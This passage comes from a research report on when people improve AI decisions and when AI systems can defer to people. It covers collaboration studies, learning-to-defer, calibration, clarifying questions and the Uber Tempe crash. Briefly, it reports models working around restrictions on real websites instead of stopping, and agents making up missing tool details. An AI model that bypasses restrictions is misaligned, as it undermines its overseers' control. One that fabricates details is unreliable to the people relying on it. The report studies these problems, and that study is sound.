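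Most of the AI in those experiments labelled or predicted things and was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. The agents repeat the search as new work appears, and by 26 October 2026 the analysis covered 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

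The comparison with AI alone uses only 54 of the 451 experiments that compared people with and without AI. The loss shrinks to 0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments, so its direction is more certain than its size. The method is also slightly biased against combinations. When a person and an AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in a given experiment has probably been a little lucky, and the combination has to beat that score. This bias can't explain the whole loss, because in decision tasks the AI alone beat people by a wide margin.

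The new analysis gives more support to dividing the work. Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the division of work may not be the cause, since experiments that use it may differ in other ways too. Participants recruited through online piecework sites gained less from AI than others did, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate what a trained official would gain.

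These analyses lag behind the technology. The 2026 version includes only peer-reviewed papers, and by the time one is published, developers have usually replaced the model it tested. If people help most where they are stronger than the AI, they should help on fewer tasks as models improve.

In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament open to any mix of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at working out which program to trust in which position. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any person, and a player who overrules one today will usually choose a worse move. This may not be true of other kinds of work, because chess has fixed rules and the program has the whole position, so a player can't supply facts that the program lacks.

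### Doctors, lawyers and advertisers

Medicine provides the best evidence that people can still add something to a strong AI. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined physicians' 40,762 diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with diagnoses by five language models. It reports that mixed groups did better than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, adding one AI model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, noticeably improved the diagnoses.

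People and models did better together because they made different kinds of errors. Suppose three judges each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and decide by majority. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. Language models learn from similar texts, so a second model may repeat the first one's mistake where a doctor would not. The comparison with groups of models shows that the improvement did not come merely from having more opinions.

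But the members of such a group don't review each other's answers. A formula can pool the diagnoses, so no doctor has to judge when the AI is wrong, which participants did badly with the hotel reviews. The result supports collecting people's independent opinions more than giving one person the final decision. Written cases also leave out what a doctor would notice when seeing the patient in person.

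When one doctor works with one AI, the results are less consistent. In 2024, Goh and colleagues reported a trial in which access to GPT-4, then a leading model, hardly improved doctors' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 alone did better than the doctors. A later study suggests that the order of work matters. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, reports that doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. When the doctor went first and ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the results were worse than ChatGPT's own. The doctors and the model were apparently the same in both arrangements, but Kahn gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

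A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 used images of skin conditions to test whether explanations help people decide when to trust an AI. Primary care doctors and lay people made diagnoses after seeing an AI's answer, either alone, with an explanation written by a language model, or with pictures of similar conditions. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 per cent when the AI was right, more than the other kinds of help. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 21.1 per cent, while the answer alone lowered it by 14.6 per cent.

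The explanations therefore made lay people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and often more confident. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. On these figures, an explained answer helps lay people overall only if the AI is right more than about 61 per cent of the time. A good model may easily be that accurate, but then the explanations help by getting people to follow it. They don't help people catch its errors, which the pair must do to outperform the AI alone.

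Doctors were harder to mislead. The AI's answer without an explanation improved their accuracy by 25.8 per cent and an explained answer by 17.7 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy. That could be useful even without better diagnoses, because an official who knows when she is unsure can phone the family or ask a colleague. The explanations in this study argued for a single answer, so Weld's display of alternatives, which reduced people's uncritical reliance on an agent, may work differently.

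The company Vals AI compared AI tools with lawyers on legal research. Kahn reports that the lawyers, who could use digital search tools, scored 69 per cent, ChatGPT scored 74, and three specialised products scored between 76 and 78. Critics objected that the study left out some of the best-known legal products. A more serious gap for this question is that no lawyer worked with the AI, so the study does not show whether a lawyer would have improved the AI's work.

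The law firm Quinn Emanuel now has AI write first drafts of memos and junior lawyers check them. Chris Kercher, a litigator there, told Kahn that the most experienced lawyers often gain the most from AI, because they can quickly see whether an argument is sound and likely to persuade a particular judge. This fits the finding that people help most at tasks they are good at, but it is one lawyer's impression of his own firm.

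Kahn also describes a study of beauty advertisements by business professors at New York University and Emory University. Advertisements made entirely by AI did best and increased clicks by 19 per cent in an online trial. Those that people made and AI then edited did worse than those that people made alone. The 2024 meta-analysis had suggested that combinations might do well in creation tasks, but this study shows that they don't always. The researchers did not test advertisements that AI made and a person then edited, and the result of the diagnosis study depended on who went first.

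### Research without an answer key

All these tasks can be scored by counting something, such as correct diagnoses or clicks. Researchers' choices of what to study are harder to score, and they are more like the hard decisions this report is about.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The model being tested has to say which proposal the researcher preferred.

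Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

This test favours people because its answers are other people's opinions. A model that recognised a good proposal the researchers had underrated would lose points. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The 77 per cent figure comes from pairs selected because someone was sure. A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* also objected that neither side could form a considered opinion, since people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model could not search the web.

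Some of the models' errors arose because they gave too much credit to proposals that stuck closely to the question being answered, such as how to make a safety test more realistic, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A developer could fix this bias without improving the model's judgement about research.

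Models do much better when experiments can show whether they are right. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. The person or model under test decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent ran them. Each problem had a score that anyone could compute. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and kept the best attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 matched these attempts with less than half the computing, at about one thirtieth of the experts' average cost.

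This need not contradict *TASTE*, because the two tests measure different skills. In TasteVal, the model is given a problem and can use each result to plan the next experiment. In *TASTE*, nobody runs the experiments, and the model has to judge which research is worth doing. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they designed TasteVal's problems to be easy to check and to give quick feedback. They also barred the experts from using AI to plan experiments, so TasteVal can't show whether an expert working with AI would have done better than Opus 5.5 alone.

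Research in political science shows a similar division within a single field. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Like *TASTE*, this test favors proposals that resemble people's work, and a proposal that nobody has pursued could still be good.

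Although AI does well on fixed problems like those in TasteVal, Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot yet do AI research alone, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

For now, ordinary office work also seems to need people to check or finish what AI models produce. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The test didn't measure how well a person and a model would do together.

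### Mathematics with and without a guide

In mathematics, AI has produced major results both with a human collaborator and without one. In early December 2026, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from 1984 about class groups. Class groups measure how far a number system departs from the usual rule that a number breaks down into primes in only one way. The proof shows that a certain part of these groups has an average size of exactly 2, as Cohen and Lenstra predicted. According to *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), Cogentic, a team of AI agents, generated the arguments.

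A week earlier, Google had published six papers that Cogentic wrote with no human involvement beyond the first prompt. Faisal reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (2026) that one of them gives a method for factoring whole numbers that improves on the best proven result since 1992. So Cogentic can do deep mathematics without human guidance. To learn what Pagano added, somebody would have to run Cogentic on the same conjecture several times without him and see how often it succeeded and how long it took.

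People still chose the problems in all these cases, and most of the famous ones had been on mathematicians' lists for decades. AI proofs can contain mistakes, and on 9 October Quanta Magazine's weekly *Transformation* dispatch ran the headline "Cracks appear in OpenAI's wall of proofs". But software such as Lean can verify every step of an argument written in its language, so a mathematician no longer has to find the errors. Officials have no such software to check a decision about a family, so mathematics is a poor guide to whether agents can do without people elsewhere.

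### When a person is likely to add something

A person is most likely to help when she knows something the AI doesn't, as an official does after phoning a family. Most of the experiments above hardly test this, because the person and the AI see the same review, picture or case description. An official who phones may do much better than the averages suggest, but the averages are a fair warning about one who only looks at the travel data again.

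The AI may also not know what the user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do. This is a commentator's impression, but it matches the models' overattention to the question in *TASTE*. The person who set the task can be far weaker at it than the AI and still be the better judge of whether the AI has done the right task. She can also correct a misunderstanding in a sentence.

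Even if a person knows nothing the AI doesn't, she can still help if she makes different mistakes and the system uses her answer sensibly. Results from the medical groups suggest asking for her opinion before she sees the AI's, then combining the two. In the diagnosis study that Kahn describes, by contrast, doctors did best when they saw ChatGPT's answer first, but the two designs use people differently. A group needs independent opinions to pool, while a doctor who makes the final decision has to see the AI's answer to find faults in it.

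Slow or missing feedback is a weaker sign that people will add something, because people may also do badly at tasks where AI does badly for this reason. Developers can train a model on thousands of experiments whose results arrive within hours, but not on thousands of careers' worth of research choices. People don't get much feedback on such choices either, which may be why the researchers in *TASTE* agreed so little at first.

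A benefits agency following this evidence would have an official gather information the records don't contain, or do a separate part of the job such as talking to claimants, rather than approve every decision. It would also keep testing the AI without the official, because an arrangement that helped with one model may do harm with a newer one.

### An experiment for hard decisions

For claims that are hard only for the machine, a convincing test would be fairly simple. The system records its decision on each claim before the official sees it, and she then confirms or changes it. The pair's results differ from the system's only on the claims she changes, so auditors need to investigate only those, without knowing who decided what. If the system was wrong on more than half of them, she improves its accuracy.

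Auditing only the claims where the official overrode the system takes much less work than comparing two separate groups of claims. To distinguish 96 per cent accuracy from 95 by the usual statistical standards, an agency would need about 6,700 claims in each group. If the system was wrong in 60 per cent of the overridden claims, auditing about 200 of them would normally be enough to show that the official was helping. The agency should also have a second AI system review a matching set of claims, because otherwise it won't know whether the second opinion needs to come from a person.

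The official's conditions have to be realistic, including her caseload and whether she has time to phone anyone. An experiment that gives her an hour for each claim is weak evidence of how she would do at an agency that gives her two minutes. The experiment should also include some rare and strange claims, like that of the family whose child had a seizure at departure, since an official who is useless on ordinary claims might be valuable on these. The agency would have to collect them over several years or invent them.

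The method fails for the hardship fund, where auditors can't establish which of two families should have received the money. Experienced people could instead judge the decisions and the reasons for them without knowing whether an official, a system or both produced them. *TASTE* shows how to make such judgements more consistent by having judges discuss their disagreements and state how confident they are. But keeping only the judgements they are confident about would remove many of the hard decisions. If the judges were all officials, the test would also favour decisions that officials would have made.

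A longer trial could avoid relying on opinions. An agency could randomly assign comparable applications to an official, to the system or to both together, and follow the families for a year. It might find that one arrangement prevented more evictions and another got more sick children into treatment. The agency would still have to decide which of those outcomes matters more before it could name a winner. Forecasting would be a useful intermediate test, because a question about next year's election is uncertain now but will eventually have a known answer. However, it would test only how well each arrangement handles uncertainty, not how it handles conflicts of values.

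## Can an AI tell when a decision is too hard for it?

An official can get a difficult claim right only if it reaches her. Unless she reviews every claim, the system has to choose which ones to send her, and it can make two kinds of mistake. It can keep a claim it then gets wrong, as it might with the family whose child had a seizure at departure. It can also send her a claim it would have got right, which takes up her time and gives her a chance to get it wrong.

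### When a machine should defer

The classic answer is a rule named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied how much more accurate a machine becomes if it may decline some cases. Under Chow's rule, a machine should defer when the expected cost of its error exceeds the cost of deferring. If *p* is the probability that the machine is right, it defers when

(1 − *p*) × cost of an error > cost of deferring

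Suppose wrongly stopping a payment does £1,000 of harm and an official's review costs £50. The system should then defer whenever it has more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the general rule that, if an error counts as 1 and deferring as *c*, the system should decide only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*.

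Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every deferral. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, object that people are also less reliable on some kinds of cases. They imagine a system that detects skin cancer but is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the system's uncertain answer. Similarly, if the doctor is biased against one group of patients, a less biased system should defer less often on that group.

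Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the machine on the accuracy of the final decision, whoever makes it. For each past case, the training counts the machine's error if the machine decided and the person's error if it deferred, so the machine learns where each is weak. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer is equivalent to the older approach if the person is equally good at every case. They tested it with three simulated decision-makers, one accurate, one heavily biased and one erratic. Deferring made the whole system more accurate or fairer even with the last two.

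Mozannar and Sontag show that when all errors count equally, the machine should ideally defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right about that case. They also show that training the machine first, then estimating and comparing the two probabilities, can fail. Suppose most claims come from separated parents, and officials get all of these right. A simple model trained on every claim has to fit both these and the remaining claims, and may end up bad at both. It would do better to leave separated parents' claims to the officials and learn the rest well. Mozannar and Sontag therefore train the model to decide and to defer at the same time, by treating "defer" as one more answer it can give, which counts as correct whenever the person was right.

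An agency can use this method only if it has past cases for which it knows both the official's decision and the right answer. It may have thousands of such cases for ordinary claims, but hardly any involving a medical emergency at an airport. The officials also change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the method to a changing set of experts, and work cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) controls how much of the workload each expert gets. But the method can't learn from hardship fund decisions, because they have no right answers.

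### A thousand cases

Suppose an agency has 900 routine cases and 100 hard ones. An AI system is right on 98 per cent of the routine cases and a person on 95 per cent. The AI is right on 60 per cent of the hard cases and the person on 85 per cent.

| Who decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| The person decides every case | 940 |
| The machine decides every case | 942 |
| The machine sends up all the hard cases and nothing else | 967 |
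| The machine sends up half the hard cases and 50 routine ones | 953 |
| The same, but the person is right on only 60 per cent of hard cases | 940.5 |

In the fourth arrangement, the machine gets 833 of its 850 routine cases right and 30 of the 50 hard cases it keeps. On average, the person gets 47.5 of her routine cases and 42.5 of her hard cases right. Of the 47 remaining errors, 20 are in hard cases the machine did not refer to her, more than in any other group.

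The machine has to be only slightly better than chance at spotting hard cases for the fallback to help. Each hard case it refers to a person adds 0.25 correct decisions on average, while each routine case subtracts 0.03. Accuracy therefore improves if more than about 11 per cent of the referred cases are hard, compared with the 10 per cent that would be hard if the machine picked cases at random.

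Better sorting mainly saves the person's time. She has to handle four cases for each extra right decision when the machine sends her exactly the hard ones, and nine when half of what she receives is routine.

If the person is no better than the machine on hard cases, the agency would be better off without her as the fallback. It gains nothing on the 50 hard cases and loses 1.5 right decisions on the routine ones. A machine that follows Chow's rule with a fixed cost of deferring would keep sending her hard cases because its confidence in them hasn't changed, while a machine that had learned to defer would stop sending them.

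### Machine metacognition

The example assumes that the machine can identify at least some of the hard cases. Johnson and colleagues argue that present AI systems are poor at this. They distinguish strategies that produce an answer, such as rules of thumb or formal calculations, from metacognitive strategies that manage them. Metacognitive strategies are ways to find the information an answer needs, choose between conflicting answers, and check whether the result makes sense.

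To defer to a person, an AI system has to notice that it doesn't understand a case, as Daphne the cardiologist did. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that language models often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and that they misjudge their own goals, their abilities and the strength of their evidence. They grant that the models have rudimentary metacognition. On easier mathematics problems, for example, a model can tell whether a step led in the right direction. Most of the cited studies are from 2024 and 2025, so they provide little evidence about the best models now.

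Their explanation may still hold after those studies are out of date. Training usually rewards a model for its output and not for the reasoning behind it, so a model may learn to produce what a wise person would say without learning when its own methods are unreliable. Johnson and colleagues also consider whether any amount of training would be enough, because a language model writes one piece of a word at a time and does little explicit planning. Such a limit is harder to believe in now that AI agents write original mathematical proofs. But an agent that can plan a proof may still not notice that a family's case is unusual.

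They list remedies, several of which they call speculative. One is to add checkpoints where the system must assess its own uncertainty and compare its answer with earlier ones. If its confidence is below a threshold, it stops and tries again or looks for outside verification. This is close to Chow's rule and fails in the same way when the confidence estimate is wrong. Another is to have independently trained systems cross-examine each other's reasoning before anyone acts on it. This could expose a careless answer, but not a mistake the systems share.

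A third remedy is to train a model in two steps, first to recognise when a situation calls for humility and then to act humbly. This seems the most useful of the three for deferral, because a model may detect its own uncertainty and answer anyway. But people have to supply examples of such situations, which is hard to do for situations nobody has thought of.

Even a system that knew its own limits perfectly could defer badly if it overestimated people's abilities. Johnson and colleagues warn that AI could make this error, which learning to defer is meant to prevent.

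Testing for wisdom is also difficult. Most existing tests of machine metacognition measure a model's confidence on narrow tasks with right answers. A test of wisdom would have to describe a situation in as much detail as real life provides, and graders would have to judge the reasoning as well as the decision. Researchers can't simply reuse the dilemmas psychologists give people, because those appear in the models' training data.

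Johnson and colleagues suggest writing new dilemmas and having experts score the models' reflections on them, or having other models do the scoring if their scores agree with each other. They think even a good test could not replace experience in the real world, and conclude that AI should be introduced there gradually. An agency could start by having officials decide every claim while the system marks the ones it would refer to them. The agency would then learn what the system misses before any family depended on it.

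### Confidence and accuracy

Researchers have measured calibration, one part of metacognition, in detail. Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system is 90 per cent sure of each of 100 answers, about 90 of them are right.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. It graded them with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. In the simplest form of the score, someone who is 90 per cent sure gets 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, with 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst, with 0.367. Two models scored better than the human tester.

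The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer usually did better, but newer models did not always do so. An agency that chooses a system for its accuracy may therefore get one that is less reliable at deferring when it should, and upgrading to a newer model may make this worse.

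To defer well, a machine has to be calibrated and also less confident about the cases it gets wrong than about the others. In the example of 1,000 cases, the machine gets 942 right, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 94.2 per cent confidence in every case. But its confidence would then be useless for choosing which cases to pass to a person.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability of success for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. When a problem the model solved is paired at random with one it didn't, the solved one had the higher probability about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

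That is clearly better than guessing, and no person knew for certain how hard the problems were either. The test was also demanding, because the model had already left out the problems it considered unlikely. Still, a system that ranked benefit claims this well would put the wrong claim first in more than a quarter of such pairs. In the example, the fallback would still raise accuracy, but the official would see many routine cases.

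A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy in models' internal activity, but the models' stated confidence followed a separate and almost unrelated signal. When the researchers read the internal estimate and steered the stated confidence to match it, calibration errors fell substantially in every model they tested. This is encouraging for developers, who can see inside their models, but an agency that rents a model over the internet usually can't and has to rely on the model's stated confidence.

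*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a different kind of model, is more pessimistic about stated confidence. It argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, not how often its own confident answers are right, and that a model trained to continue a text does not naturally decline to continue. Developers can adjust the stated confidence from outside the model. If a system is right only 80 per cent of the time when it claims to be 95 per cent sure, they can treat its 95 as 80. But this correction is based on past cases and becomes unreliable when new cases are different, and unfamiliar cases are one of the main reasons for having a human fallback.

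### Asking when instructions are unclear

Sometimes a decision is hard for an agent only because it lacks information. If an official tells an agent to close inactive claims, "inactive" could mean that the family hasn't been in touch or hasn't received a payment for a year. Asking the official which she meant would settle the matter, so she doesn't need to take over.

Language models have tended not to ask when something is unclear. *AgentAbstain* (2026), reviewing earlier tests, reports that ten models all asked too few clarifying questions and that the problem grew worse as conversations went on. In another test, agents that lacked a detail needed for a tool tended to make it up. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the problem to developers mainly training models to answer questions, not to decide when to ask them.

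*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports experiments in which models told to ask clarifying questions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li and colleagues therefore train models with separate rewards for asking useful questions and for knowing when to ask. The first reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer, and the second depends on whether the query was ambiguous.

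Training of this kind can work well. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, more than any other method in the comparison, but went ahead without asking on the rest, about one in seven. Across vague and clear instructions together, it made the right choice between asking and answering 83.95 per cent of the time. This figure matters because an agent could score 100 per cent on vague instructions alone by asking every time.

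Newer tests also penalise unnecessary questions. *AgentAbstain* pairs each task on which an agent should hold back with a similar one on which it should act. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), HiL-Bench penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask for help when they should. The same paper cites a proof that agents have to keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. If that holds for ordinary agents, they will still need to ask after learning a user's preferences.

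The person must also be able to answer the agent's question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 software tasks with missing information and a simulated user. The user could usually answer questions about the program's observable behaviour, but not about its internal state. Extra questions wasted effort, and the irrelevant material they added cancelled out whatever the agent learned. A benefits agent should therefore ask a parent "Did you take the flight?" rather than "Were you ordinarily resident during the relevant period?", even if the second question is the legal test.

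### How often a working agent stops

Tests with prepared instructions can't show how agents behave in ordinary use. The best public evidence of this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Its unit of measurement was the turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

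Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, according to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4 per cent of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1 per cent.

Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of stops. Another 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11 per cent were to get approval before acting. When people interrupted Claude, 32 per cent of the time they did so to supply missing technical context or to correct it. In some of those cases, Claude probably should have stopped to ask.

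Users interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience, from 5 per cent of turns among those with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. They also approved fewer actions in advance. New users let Claude run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, but acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

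These results suggest that Claude has some sense of which tasks are hard, but they measure how often it stopped, not whether it stopped at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that a feature that makes Claude plan before acting may have affected the numbers. If Claude confidently makes a wrong assumption and the user doesn't notice, Claude doesn't ask and the user doesn't interrupt, so the worst failures appear in neither count. Claude also classified the sessions itself, and nearly all of them involved software, where mistakes are easier to find.

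An agent that asks good questions may still carry on when it meets a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that when the company's models took unintended actions on real websites, they mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Better calibration would not be enough to prevent this, because an agent can be certain that it has met a restriction and still look for a way around it.

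### Errors made with full confidence

Chow's rule, learning to defer and Johnson and colleagues' checkpoints all depend on some sign that the system is uncertain. If the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence, it won't pass the case to a person.

Some errors of this kind are unavoidable even with perfect calibration. If a system is 99 per cent sure of each of 100,000 claims, about 1,000 will be wrong, but a confidence threshold can only refer all of the claims to a person or none of them.

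Other confident errors happen because the system has no way to represent what makes a case unusual, such as a medical emergency. If all the information it has fits emigration, nothing lowers its confidence. Collecting more ordinary claims would make it even more confident. Madras and colleagues cite earlier work that found it especially difficult for a model to learn to detect gaps in what it has learned about rare cases.

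Lowering the system's confidence in every claim would not solve this, because it would send many more ordinary claims to people for review, and the strange one might still rank among the most certain. The agency has to look for such errors with a method that doesn't depend on the system's confidence.

One method is to audit a random sample of the decisions the system was sure about. If officials investigate 500 claims on which it was 99 per cent confident, they should find about five errors. If they find 15, the system is overconfident and the agency can adjust the threshold. But samples measure common errors well and often miss rare ones. If a mistake affects one claim in 1,000, a sample of 500 will miss it about 61 per cent of the time.

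Another method is to get information from another source. A second system may help if it uses different records, and the family often knows at once that the decision is wrong. If an agency tells people what it is about to do and gives them time to object, it can catch errors that neither the system nor the official suspected. This works less well for people who have moved house, can't read the letter or are in hospital with a sick child.

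### Sending up whole classes of decision

An agency can also decide in advance that a person must handle every decision of a certain kind, however confident the system is. HMRC's later practice of checking with parents before suspending payments is similar. It would have protected the family with the unused booking even if nobody had noticed that the booking was odd. The software only has to detect that it is about to suspend a payment, which is far easier than detecting a hard case.

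Such rules also exist for AI agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, Claude Code needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started. Whether it needs permission depends on the type of action, not on how sure Claude is. But the user can turn this requirement off, and the growing share of sessions without approvals suggests that many users do. If a class rule is meant to protect people other than the user, such as families who receive benefits, the user shouldn't be able to remove it.

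Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. That objection is much weaker if approval is required only for irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the company whose 1,000 agents take 60,000 actions an hour would have 480 to review, which eight reviewers could handle at a minute each. An agency that stops payments would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions, since about half the actions in the sample were software work.

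A rule that sends a whole class of cases to a person can work better than the machine's own judgement if the class is well chosen. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose a rule sends 200 cases, 80 of them hard, to the original person, who is right on 85 per cent of hard cases. The number of correct decisions rises to 958.4, compared with 953 when the machine picked 100 cases itself, but she has twice as many cases to decide. Sending her every case would lower the total to 940, slightly worse than having no person at all.

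Class rules are most useful where there is no right answer. The agency could not use a calibration study to determine when a system is confident enough to choose between the two families applying to the hardship fund. But it already knows that such choices will arise whenever the money runs short, so it can reserve them for an official rather than rely on the system to recognise them, as Chang wants machines to do. It can enforce this by giving the system no authority to make the payment, so the rule holds even if the system misjudges the case or tries to get around an instruction.

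A class rule covers only the classes that somebody has thought of. HMRC added its check with parents only after families had lost money. An agency could start with a broad list and shorten it as audits show which classes are safe to leave to the system. Until then, many of the cases that reach the official would be routine, and once she has learned to expect easy cases, she may no longer get 85 per cent of the hard ones right.

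## Can people take over when the AI hands a decision back?

An official who has learned to expect easy cases may be a poor fallback for the hard ones. The best-documented example comes from driving. On 18 March 2018 a test car with Uber's self-driving system was following a set route through Tempe, Arizona. One employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Shortly before 10 pm the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

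### Six seconds in Tempe

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the car and its operator were doing.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
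| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches the label between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 1.5 | Changes the label to "bicycle", then back to "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, holds off braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |

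The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause. But it also found that Uber had removed several other safeguards and done little to keep her attentive.

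Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it relabelled the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was walking towards the car's lane. Once it predicted a collision, it waited a second before braking, because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the system didn't alert her.

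Uber had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera facing each operator. Yet the few reviews they did in the year before the crash had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

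The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, and Uber could have designed the system to alert the operator when a label changed. To stop in time, she had to brake at least 2.1 seconds before impact. An alert when the label first changed would have left her about three seconds to look up, see the pedestrian and start braking. But labels may also change in harmless situations, and an operator who hears a needless alert every few minutes will soon ignore the alerts. Better software would have helped more than a better handover. When Uber simulated the crash with a later version, the system identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time without the operator.

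### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are badly suited to monitoring an automated system and doing the tasks it can't. Designers often automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, she wrote, but they leave him whatever they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection and may include the most difficult ones. He also has to monitor a control system that the company installed because it does the job better than he does. If the computer considers more factors than he can, and works faster, he can't check its decisions as it makes them.

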